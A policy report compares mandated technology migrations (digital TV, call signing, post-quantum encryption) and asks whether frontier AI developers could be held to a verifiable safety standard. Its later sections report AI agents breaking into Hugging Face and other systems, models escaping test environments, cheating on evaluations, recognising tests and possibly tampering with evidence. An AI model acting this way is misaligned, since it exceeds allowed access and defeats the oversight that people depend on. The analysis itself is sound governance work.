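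The number of unready households halved during the delay, but it had already been falling quickly. It dropped by about 2 million in January, when people still expected a February deadline, and by about 3 million over the following three months. The decline may have slowed because postponement made the task seem less urgent, though the remaining households were probably also the hardest to reach. If January's pace had continued, nearly 5 million would still have been unready on 17 February. The delay therefore spared roughly 2 million households a sudden loss of service, but many stations had to run two transmitters for four more months and the buyers of the spectrum had to wait.

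Many of the 2 million would have lost service only briefly, since a household can buy a converter box after losing its signal. By the end of August 2009, Nielsen counted about 700,000 homes that were still unready. But the coupon money had run out in January, so poorer households could have waited weeks for help. Congress had a good reason to postpone the date, though it could have avoided the delay by paying for enough coupons in 2008.

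The 2009 deadline for ending analogue broadcasts also exempted low-power stations, which often serve rural areas, as Goldstein told a House subcommittee in *Digital Television Transition* (2008). Many of these stations kept broadcasting in analogue for years, and the last did not have to stop until 2021.

### Signing telephone calls

Fraudsters often spoof phone numbers, making a false number appear on the recipient's phone. The telephone industry designed a countermeasure called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the company that puts a call onto the network attaches a digital signature and a grade. An A means the company knows who the customer is and that they have the right to use the number. A B means it knows who the customer is but not whether they have that right. A C means it knows neither, often because the call came from another network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and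 can use the grade when deciding whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

In 2018 the industry set up its own body to decide who could sign calls. That body's annual report, STI-GA (2026), praises the industry's ability to react quickly. But signing calls mainly protects other companies' customers, and companies earn money from the illegal calls they carry. Congress passed the TRACED Act in December 2019, and the FCC then required telephone companies to adopt the call-signing system by 30 June 2021.

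The FCC made several exceptions. Companies with 100,000 or fewer lines got two more years to comply because the cost was high relative to their revenue. The FCC later decided that small companies without their own networks were a likely source of illegal calls, and moved their deadline up to June 2022. It refused to extend the other small companies' deadline beyond June 2023, partly because of network effects, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. The TRACED Act exempts older telephone equipment that does not use internet protocols, with no end date.

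Another exemption covers companies that cannot obtain the credentials needed to sign calls. FCC staff examined the 338 companies claiming it and found that 272 had given a reason that belonged to a different exemption and another 57 had not justified their claim. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), published in May, proposes abolishing this exemption.

The FCC's strongest enforcement tool is the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which every phone company must describe what it does to stop illegal robocalls. Companies may not accept calls from any company missing from the database, so removal cuts a company off from almost everyone its customers want to reach. The database held 10,872 filings in April 2026. On 13 November the FCC removed eight companies that had ignored requests to help trace suspicious calls, and gave the rest of the industry two days to block their calls.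 *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests* (Keith, 2026) puts the number removed since January 2025 at more than 1,400. The FCC removed most of those in August 2025 because their filings were deficient, so the total doesn't show how many robocallers it has stopped.

The share of calls that arrive with a signature has risen and fallen. TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls, measured 49 per cent in October 2024 and 38 per cent in September 2025. Its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) puts the share at 54.8 per cent, the highest yet. These figures cover only calls received by the company's customers. TNS (2026), another vendor, found that the seven largest companies sign about 85 per cent of the calls they exchange with other companies, and smaller ones about 20 per cent.

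Much of the shortfall comes from older networks. If a signed call passes through old equipment, the signature is lost. Some companies simply choose the cheapest route, but a group of trade associations told the FCC that scammers use the old routes deliberately. The FCC has proposed to ban that practice and to make companies block unsigned calls that reach them over modern connections. It also asked whether such blocking would lead dishonest companies to stop using modern connections.

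The grades help somewhat in identifying robocalls, which made up 1.6 per cent of A-grade calls and 7.8 per cent of C-grade calls in August 2026, according to TransNexus. But the caller pays the company that awards the grade, and the ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71 per cent of the calls they signed. TNS found that 17 per cent of confirmed spoofed calls had an A.

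The data do not clearly show whether unwanted calls have fallen. Americans received just under 3.8 billion robocalls in October 2025, about 55 per cent of them unwanted, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). That followed seven months of decline, but YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, expected another rise. Its annual estimates were about 50 billion in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, so the total did not fall in the first three years. Robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission dropped from about 3.4 million in 2021 to 1.1 million in 2024. Better blocking may explain part of that drop, but people may also have stopped answering unknown numbers or grown tired of complaining. The signatures have probably made some spoofing harder without greatly reducing the number of robocalls.

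### What regulators had and what they lacked

The three mandates compare as follows against the five conditions for a binding deadline.

| Condition | GSM | Digital television | Signed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of something holdouts need | Strong: spectrum | Strong: broadcasting licences | Strong: access to other companies' networks |
| A way to see who has moved | Strong | Strong | Partial: signatures can vanish on the way |
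| A working replacement | About a year late | Strong, except where reception was poor | Partial: does not work on older networks |
| Ability to bear the cost of a cut-off | Hardly tested | Too weak in February 2009, sufficient in June | Strong for small companies, untested for large ones |
| No easy way round | Strong | Strong: cable and satellite also freed the spectrum | Weak |

Regulators had strong control in all three cases, so control alone can't explain the different results. The FCC can cut off a telephone company much more easily than Congress could turn off a voter's television. But viewers couldn't keep watching the old broadcasts once full-power stations stopped them, whereas a scammer can still send calls through an old network.

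Regulators could encourage companies to adopt a standard by offering or withholding spectrum. Mobile operators that adopted GSM got new bands, and television stations got a second channel while they prepared to switch to digital. Governments could also pay to help people whom companies had little reason to help. Google and Mozilla helped pay for free website certificates, but the public budget for converter boxes, which let older televisions receive digital broadcasts, eventually exceeded $2 billion. Regulators could use the law to compel firms that had nothing to gain from them, such as the television manufacturers that had to install digital tuners.

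Regulators were much slower than the browser makers. American television made its final switch 12 years after the 1997 law that set the first deadline, while Apple gave certificate authorities about six months' notice of its limit. Regulators took longer partly because they gave the people affected a hearing, which website owners largely lacked when Apple acted. Other delays came from exemptions that officials took years to review, and from a law about radio bands that stayed in force after the technology it was written for had become outdated.

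Elected officials also find it hard to keep a deadline when many people are about to lose something. Congress postponed the end of analogue television, and the European Union has postponed some of its requirements for AI systems. Congress did keep the second television deadline, but by then it had paid for more converter-box coupons and hundreds of stations had already switched to digital, so keeping the deadline was easier than postponing it again.

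A government could set a deadline for frontier developers, enforce it by law and help pay for testing. But developers don't need a broadcasting licence or a rival's network to reach customers, so the government would have to create some other permission they can't do without, or act through their suppliers.

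## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Governments now want companies to change their encryption, but these companies have neither losses they can count, as shops did with counterfeit cards, nor a known date when their systems will stop working, as television viewers did. Their present encryption works, and breaking it would take a quantum computer far larger than any that exists. Upgrading costs money now, while a company that delays may notice no loss for decades. Of these migrations, this one most resembles adopting a common safety standard for AI, because developers would also pay now to prevent disasters whose likelihood and timing experts dispute.

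### What a quantum computer could break

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use a key exchange to agree on a secret key over a line that others can tap, and then encrypt everything they send with that key. The bank's computer proves its identity with a digital signature. Both are forms of public-key cryptography, which depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and impractical in reverse. RSA, a widely used method, relies on multiplying large prime numbers. A computer can multiply two of them in an instant, but no ordinary computer could recover the primes from their product in a useful time.

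In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could quickly break RSA encryption. Nobody knows when such a machine will exist. Google warned in March 2026 that it could be as early as 2029, while Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* put practical machines years or even decades away. In 2019 Google researchers estimated that breaking a standard RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 they lowered the estimate to fewer than a million.

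A spy can record encrypted traffic today, store it and read it once a quantum computer can break the encryption. NSA (2026), the US National Security Agency's announcement of its own measures, describes adversaries as already doing this, which is called "harvest now, decrypt later". Digital signatures are at risk only once such a computer exists, because a signature forged then can't be used to log in to a bank today. But its owner could forge a software maker's signature and send malicious updates to every device that still accepted it.

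The replacement algorithms run on ordinary computers. The US standards agency, NIST, published the main ones in 2024, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Both hide a secret in a long list of equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. If the answers were exact, anyone could find the secret with school algebra. But school algebra magnifies the errors at each step until they swamp the result, and nobody has found a fast method that avoids this, even for a quantum computer. Mathematicians call the underlying structures lattices. Many companies run an old and a new key exchange together, so that an attacker would have to break both.

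### Acting before the date is known

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a test for when to start replacing encryption. Suppose data must stay secret for x years, migration will take y years, and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption is z years away. If x + y is greater than z, some of the data will be exposed. A hospital whose records must stay private for 20 years, and which needs five years to migrate, is safe only if no such machine appears within 25 years. It should start now whether the machine is expected in 2030 or 2045. A shop protecting card numbers that expire in three years has much less reason to hurry.

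A company may still delay migrating when it ought to do so early. Suppose that migrating early costs it $4 million more than waiting for its equipment to wear out. If a quantum computer arrived in the meantime, it would cause $100 million of damage, of which the company would bear $20 million and its customers the rest. The company should migrate early if the chance of this is above 4 per cent, but if it counts only its own losses, it will wait unless the chance is above 20 per cent. By this calculation, an expert who puts the chance at 6 per cent and one who puts it at 18 per cent should both favour a deadline and expect the company to wait without one.

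The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer deciding how much to spend on preventing an accident that would mostly hurt others. An enforcer can act without knowing when the danger will arrive, but it needs enough evidence that the risk justifies the cost and some way to make firms act on losses they would not bear themselves.

### The deadlines compared

| Who set the date | What should happen, and when | Whom it covers | What a latecomer loses |
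|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | New commercial systems support the new algorithms from 2027; older ones that cannot support them go by 2030 | US national security systems and their suppliers | Suppliers lose sales |
| White House | The most important systems change key exchange by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031; the rest follow by 2035 | Federal agencies, with national security systems on a separate track | Agencies answer to the White House |
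| NIST | 2048-bit RSA signatures become deprecated (discouraged) in 2030; all older RSA methods become disallowed by 2035, as proposed | Federal agencies and makers of products they buy | Products can lose approval for federal use |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Large organisations have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035 | Nobody by law; it is advice | Nothing directly |
| European Union roadmap | Member states start by the end of 2026, convert high-risk uses by the end of 2030 and as many others as feasible by 2035 | Member states, as a recommendation | Nothing directly |
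| Google | The company finishes its own migration by 2029 | Google | Some of its reputation |

Accounts disagree about the deadline in the White House order that President Trump signed on 22 June 2026. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, described the order as moving the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that agencies have until 2035 to finish and that the earlier dates apply only to high-value and high-impact systems. The second account is more likely, because The Hacker News also limits the 2030 and 2031 dates to those systems. Two days after the order, White House budget director Vought told agencies how to carry it out in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The budget office had also set deadlines for IPv6, and agencies missed many of them without losing their connections.

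The NSA's purchasing rule is the most likely of these deadlines to be enforced. From 1 January 2027, suppliers can't sell new equipment for use in national security systems unless it supports the new algorithms on the agency's approved list, CNSA 2.0. The NSA can enforce the rule by declining a purchase, without switching anything off. It has less power over systems already in use, because a military unit may depend on a radio that nobody can upgrade. FedScoop's *NSA sets 2035 deadline for adoption of post-quantum cryptography* reported in 2022 that the agency's first timetable gave routers until 2030 and browsers, servers and cloud services until 2033.

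Google's 2029 target doesn't commit other companies, but Google can do much, though not all, of the migration itself. Computer Weekly's *Google targets 2029 for post-quantum cyber readiness* quoted Google's security chief, Heather Adkins, as hoping that an ambitious timeline would speed up the rest of the industry. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, and Microsoft have set the same date. Mascellino's *Google Targets 2027 for First Major Post-Quantum Security Milestone* (2026) reports that Google's cloud business plans to deal with the stored-data risk by the end of 2027 and with signatures by the end of 2028. The cloud business also warned that some hardware may take until after 2029 and that customers must update their own software.

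### The warnings of December 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An unreleased version of its Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of the underlying lattice problems. Anthropic said the result had no practical consequences for today's systems but reduced its confidence in the long-term security of the two standards. The company had shown the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing.

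Several members of that group thought a real attack was a long way off. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reported that Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University thought such an attack would need unrealistic computing resources. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

Two days after Anthropic's announcement, the NSA told operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new algorithms. UA.News' *National Security Agency outlines six steps for transition to post-quantum cryptography* reports that, under the NSA's guidance, operators should first list the systems that use old algorithms, then upgrade web connections. They should also modernise certificate authorities, replace certificates and software signatures, install available updates, and isolate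 whatever they cannot fix quickly. The NSA told them to remove several widely used methods that it does not approve, but did not say that anyone had broken those methods. It allowed longer RSA keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change.

The NSA said that more than one AI company had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use. It did not name the companies or the methods, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's papers were among the discoveries. In a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it concluded that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies still asked industry to upgrade quickly. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) noted that their statement set no timetable or technical requirements. Without knowing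 what the companies found, outsiders can't judge how much more urgent the change has become. The NSA left the lattice-based standards in its guidance, which suggests it still considers them safer than the methods they replace.

Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they "strongly support" the government's guidance. Google published its own endorsement the next day, in Adkins' *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Their support should help, since these companies run much of the software that has to change. But it required little of them, because several had been working on the migration for years and some sell cloud services that include the new algorithms. Their endorsement is weaker evidence of whether rivals would accept a rule that delayed their products.

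### Fast key exchange, slow signatures

By December 2026, 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Earlier that year, Help Net Security's *Google races to secure encryption before quantum threats arrive* reported a Trusted Computing Group count in which 91 per cent of businesses had no formal plan to migrate. Both figures can be right because a business's web traffic can gain protection without the business doing anything.

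A key exchange involves only the two ends of a connection. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers, and a few others, including Cloudflare, handle incoming connections for millions of websites. Once a browser maker and Cloudflare had each updated their software, every visit from that browser to a Cloudflare site could use ML-KEM. No certificate authority had to approve the change, and older browsers could still connect as before. Each upgraded connection was immediately protected against spies, whatever other companies did. The 73 per cent figure covers only key exchange on one company's network and leaves out much of what businesses run internally.

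Replacing signatures requires more parties to act. The certificate authority must issue a new kind of certificate, the website must install it, and the visitor's software must be able to check it. Even then, as with SHA-1, visitors are not fully protected until browsers refuse the old certificates, so a website gains little by switching early.

The new signatures are also large. A common signature today is 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420. Opening a secure web connection typically means sending about five signatures and two public keys. These total less than half a kilobyte with the most compact methods now in use, but would total almost 15 kilobytes with ML-DSA, which is enough to slow some connections.

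Google is working on Merkle Tree Certificates, which would avoid most of this overhead. An authority gathers many certificates into a batch, combines their fingerprints in pairs until one is left, and signs it. Each website then sends a short proof that its certificate belongs to the batch. For a batch of a million certificates, the proof needs about 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Jason Soroko of the certificate authority Sectigo told Mascellino that the method would keep the overhead near current levels.

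Hardware is harder to change. Many devices check a signature before they start, using a key that the manufacturer built into a chip so that no one, including the owner, could alter it. The NSA warned that buying such equipment without the new algorithms could "require costly hardware replacement", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

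### Whether early deadlines waste money

Sceptics doubt that a quantum computer able to break encryption is close enough to justify the expense. In 2025 the computer scientists Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus argued that published demonstrations of quantum factoring had used numbers chosen to be easy, and reproduced the results with an abacus and a dog. After Anthropic's announcement, other experts pointed out that quantum computers were still years from use outside laboratories and that RSA was unaffected. If the sceptics are right, organisations with tight deadlines will scrap working equipment to guard against a threat that might not appear before the equipment wears out. Hospitals and small utilities, which have few specialists, would find the cost hardest to bear.

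The new algorithms might fail too, and early adopters would then have to pay for a second replacement. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a candidate NIST was still considering, in about an hour on an ordinary processor. In July 2026 an Anthropic model recovered working keys for a test version of HAWK, another candidate, within a few hours, according to *Quantum Security & PQC*. Neither was a finished standard, so these failures partly show that the selection process works. But the November papers concern finished standards, which gives the sceptics a better argument than they had before.

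Supporters of early deadlines reply that migration is slow. The NSA has said that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported. If so, an organisation that waited until a quantum computer was clearly on the way would start far too late. Doubts about lattices would not justify staying with RSA either, because a much smaller quantum computer could break RSA, as Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, noted. An organisation can limit the risk of paying twice by combining old and new methods and by making its systems easy to update.

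The reply is strongest for new equipment. Suppose a $1,000 router lasts ten years, and a version that can run the new algorithms costs $50 more. A buyer who saves the $50 but has to replace the router after five years loses half its value, $500. The better version is therefore worth buying if the chance of early replacement is above 10 per cent, and the government's deadlines make early replacement likely for many federal buyers. The case for hurrying to replace equipment is weaker if it protects only short-lived data. In December Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, similarly urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to move faster, but recommended "a measured approach" for most users.

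The NSA announced its timetable two years before NIST had finished the standards. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said he wanted people to plan and budget without getting ahead of the standards process. The agency could announce early because the compulsory dates came later, which left time for NIST to finish and for manufacturers to build products. An enforcer could also announce a deadline for AI developers before the details of a safety standard were settled, but it would need to be similarly confident that someone could finish the standard in time.

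## Whether an AI safety standard can be written and checked

Two of the five conditions for a binding deadline depend on the standard itself. Developers need a finished standard that they can follow at a bearable cost, which is the AI counterpart of a working replacement, and the enforcer needs a way to see who is following it. Encryption met both conditions, since NIST published the new algorithms and anyone who connects to a website can see whether it uses them. A standard for AI models can be partly written, but checking who complies is much harder.

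### What a certificate for a model would prove

A browser can check a website's certificate in milliseconds because it checks very little. It does not examine the business behind the site, and a fraudster can get a valid certificate for an address he owns.

An AI model's trained parameters are stored as a file. An auditor could run that file through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint, then digitally sign the fingerprint together with a list of the tests it had performed and an expiry date. A cloud company about to host the model could recompute the fingerprint and check the signature without repeating any tests. Most customers could not do this, because they use the model over the internet and never hold the file.

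The signature would prove only that an auditor had examined that file. Further training changes the fingerprint, and developers update their models often. An unchanged file can also become more dangerous if the developer gives the model new tools or switches off a filter. In July, OpenAI's agents ran with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so a certificate for a public product would not have covered them. Browsers also could not block a model that never leaves the company.

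Checking the signature on a model's certificate would be quick, but auditing the model before signing would be slow. A certificate authority only has to confirm who controls a web address, while a model's auditor must first know what to look for and what result counts as a pass. The developers' own frameworks differ on both.

### Three frameworks and one risk

Cyberattack capability is a fair test of how close the developers are to agreeing on a common text, because their models have already broken into real systems. The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

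| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Anthropic (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers safeguards | High: the model automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: it does this alone against many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | One level: the model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No cyber threshold in this policy |
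| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An "appropriate governance function", which the company does not name | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and a separate trust |
| What follows | High: security controls, plus safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A recommended level of security, plus safeguards and a written safety case before external release | Nothing specific to cyberattacks; regular reports assess the company's overall catastrophic risk |

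OpenAI's column may soon be out of date, because *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns automated research. None covers cyberattacks. This does not mean that the company ignores them, since it deals with some legal duties in separate documents. But a common standard would require Anthropic to accept a cyberattack threshold, which it has left out of its main policy.

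Suppose a developer trains a model that can break into a well-defended company network without help, and for now uses it only internally. Under OpenAI's framework, the model would be rated at least High, so large-scale internal use would require safeguards against the model misbehaving. Google DeepMind's cyber level requires such safeguards only before external release, though the company recommends protecting the model from theft and has a separate level for models that might evade human oversight. Anthropic would have to assess the risk of the model committing sabotage if staff relied on it heavily and gave it access to sensitive systems.

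OpenAI's cyber rule is therefore the only one of the three that clearly covers dangerous use inside the company. But good wording was evidently not enough to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face 15 months after the rule took effect.

OpenAI has also applied the Critical level in practice. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the possibility before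 it was certain. But OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had reached the Critical level, what safeguards would be adequate and whether it had them.

Outside critics have complained about this kind of discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and said it was very unclear how much assurance against misuse would be enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found that the new section on governance was thin and that the company still relied on its own judgement. An enforcer would struggle to apply a threshold such as "many hardened real-world critical systems" until someone had decided which systems count and how many are needed to meet it.

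A common text could be written for the steps around the threshold. All three companies identify dangerous capabilities, test for them, strengthen their protections, argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and have someone senior approve the decision. A standard could give those documents the same headings and due dates. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also both describe security using levels from the research institute RAND, with higher levels for better-resourced attackers.

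Developers disagree about whether internal use needs the same care as release, whether reaching a threshold should ever stop development, and how specific the safeguards should be. Anthropic used to define future safety levels by listing controls, but now finds such lists "overly rigid" and would rather have each developer make a strong argument that its system is safe.

All three developers make some allowance for rivals. Google DeepMind may judge a release acceptable partly because other public models are as capable and have few safeguards. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved a similar right. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its close competitors can show that they have contained the risk. These clauses are understandable, since one developer's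 caution achieves less if an equally dangerous model is already available, but together they let the least careful developer weaken the others' commitments. A common minimum standard would make the clauses matter less. Anthropic cites this collective problem as its reason for separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

### What an outsider can verify

A requirement to publish documents is the easiest to check. Anthropic has promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and anyone can see whether it appears on time. The work that the documents describe is harder to check. On a page about its policy, Anthropic (2026) keeps a review from October 2024 in which it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason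 step by step. The company thought both lapses posed minimal risk. But the second could have hidden a dangerous capability, and an outsider would have needed the test records to discover the lapse.

Incident reports are harder to check, because an investigator can compare a report with the victim's own records but cannot count the incidents that nobody reported. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but the Australian government learned of its breach only from OpenAI. A reporting duty therefore needs a penalty for concealment and protection for employees who speak up. Anthropic already promises its staff an anonymous channel and protection from retaliation, and other developers could easily copy both.

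An auditor needs access to a company to check its security controls. Google DeepMind's recommended level may include background checks, isolated environments for untrusted data, and incident response at all hours. An auditor can check each of these from records and interviews, and can hire people to attempt a break-in. The audit covers only the time of the visit, and a failed break-in doesn't prove that a better attacker would fail. A list of controls is still much easier to verify than a strong argument of the kind Anthropic prefers. A company can adapt such an argument to new threats, but two competent auditors might disagree about whether it succeeds.

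Outsiders can repeat a developer's capability tests if they get the same model with the same safeguards switched off, but the result may still depend on how they score it. For example, METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gave the low figure. METR did not consider its estimates robust.

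Suppose a standard required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would be far below the limit under one scoring rule and far above it under the other. A standards body could quickly choose a rule, but it isn't obvious which one it should choose. An attempt that involved cheating is weak evidence of whether a model can do honest work, but finding a way round a restriction is close to what an attacker does. For cyber risk, discarding every such attempt could remove the most relevant evidence.

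The hardest claim to verify is that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers and users intend. Serious misbehaviour may be rare, and testers can only sample what a model does. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing nothing wrong in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the fraction is below p, a tester needs about 3/p clean runs. Running 1,200 clean tests, one for each agent on the July message board, would rule out only rates above about 1 in 400. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs. Even at that rate, a model that does ten million tasks a day could go wrong 100 times a day.

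Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. If they do, even a very large number of clean runs may prove little.

Testers can also gather evidence by reading a model's written reasoning or studying its internal workings. Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind a risk assessment, so an auditor might have to consider whether the model had tampered with the evidence. No auditor currently knows enough to certify that a model is aligned, but a standard can require a developer to disclose its evidence about alignment and let others criticise it.

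### What embedded evaluators could see

An outside test usually begins when a developer hands over a finished model. By then the developer has chosen which version to test and when, and the evaluator cannot see training runs, abandoned models or warnings that staff dismissed. An evaluator embedded at the developer could watch the work as it happens.

The July incident illustrates the difference. An evaluator with continuing access to alerts and staff could have learned in late May that agents were already reaching the internet. The evaluator could then have asked why one team's discovery had not changed another team's tests, though it is less certain that anyone would have listened.

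Embedded evaluators could also examine things that a test score leaves out, such as how hard the developer tried to draw out a model's abilities, whether it repeated a test until it got a convenient result, and whether the safeguards in its report were still running a month later. This comes closest to showing an enforcer which developers are following the standard.

An evaluator with continuing access may come to share the developer's assumptions after working beside the same people for years. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can be stationed at one nuclear plant. A few evaluators also can't follow everything that thousands of employees and many more AI agents do. If one organisation has people inside several developers, it will learn who is ahead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that knowledge made the race more dangerous. And unless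 the evaluator can publish its findings or notify someone with authority, a developer can ignore them.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports would be a reasonable starting point for checking a common standard. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on pleasing Anthropic and similar firms. They see almost everything and may publish criticism if they leave out confidential details. However, Anthropic has to commission a review only if its trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

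Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators when Amodei published his essay in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. There is little public information about what has happened since. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company isolates models during research, then tests their alignment and closely monitors them once staff begin to use them. An embedded evaluator would need to watch these activities, and the company's description of them cannot replace the evaluator's. A better sign of progress would be a first report written by an evaluator without the company's approval, including a list of what the evaluator requested but did not receive.

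### The standards that already exist

Developers could build on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 that covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess its risks, assign responsibility for them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds, and an accredited company can certify that it does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites this standard and NIST's risk management framework among its influences. ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any organisation that makes or uses AI and sets no limit on what a model may be able to do, so certification was never meant to guarantee that models stay contained. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025 and has since confirmed that its models escaped their test environments.

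The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards to support the EU's AI law, mainly for high-risk uses such as hiring. A separate code of practice covers the most capable general-purpose models. CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025, which suggests that a committee may need a long time to write a standard even when a law depends on it.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, is the closest thing the United States has to a public testing laboratory for frontier models. It tests developers' models under voluntary agreements. It has also tested DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't prevent such tests, but the Center can't see how that developer trains its models or what it doesn't release.

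The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives rival developers a place to compare methods and publishes technical reports on how companies apply their safety frameworks. Its members could turn those reports into common practice fairly quickly, but they would be writing their own rules.

Two newer efforts are closer to a common safety standard. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn broad international standards into criteria that an assessor can check. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says Appia aims to make practices work across organisations, countries and supply chains. The day before Appia's launch, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to help write a framework for the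 most advanced general-purpose models, covering their cyber and biological risks. INCITS, the committee doing that work, is part of the established American system for making standards by consensus, which should give it more legitimacy than a private group of developers but will probably make it slower.

The planned SAFA would cover some of the same ground. A developer could soon face several overlapping texts and choose the easiest. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, noted that it was unclear what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it. Work since then has produced more candidates to write the standards than answers about what they should cover.

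### Whether it is too early

One objection to setting a standard now is that the methods are immature, and a standard would preserve them after researchers had found better ones. Anthropic's own policy is good evidence for this. The first version, from 2023, called for tests every three months and a safety margin that would hold while a model's effective computing power grew sixfold. Within about a year, the company had doubled the interval because the shorter one was rushing its testers. It had also dropped the fixed margin because nobody could predict it with confidence. After rewriting the policy in February 2026, Anthropic revised it four times in less than five months, and three of those revisions changed how the policy defined a dangerous capability.

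A regulator or standards committee would have struggled to keep pace. If the 2023 numbers had been binding on the whole industry, developers might have spent years meeting a margin that the leading company no longer believed in. Europe's satellite broadcasters had a similar experience with the MAC television standard.

The reply is that a standard can keep the process fixed and let the tests change. Anthropic's history also supports this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required it to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and update the policy regularly, and later versions kept both duties. The July 2026 version still includes the officer. Web certificates work the same way. Each certificate names the method its issuer used to sign it, so browser makers could retire SHA-1, an older method, without redesigning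 the whole system.

A safety standard could require outside testing before certain decisions and list the current tests in an annex, where each test would lapse on a set date unless renewed. This would not work if developers had to renegotiate the list from scratch every few months, so the standard would also need a small technical body with authority to change the annex.

A developer can meet every process requirement and still release a dangerous model. Each year Anthropic commissions an outside check on whether it followed its main procedures, but the check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A less careful company could hold every meeting and publish every report on time, then approve whatever it had already decided to do. So someone outside the company must be able to reject a bad safety argument. Anthropic agrees that third parties should ultimately decide which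 arguments are adequate.

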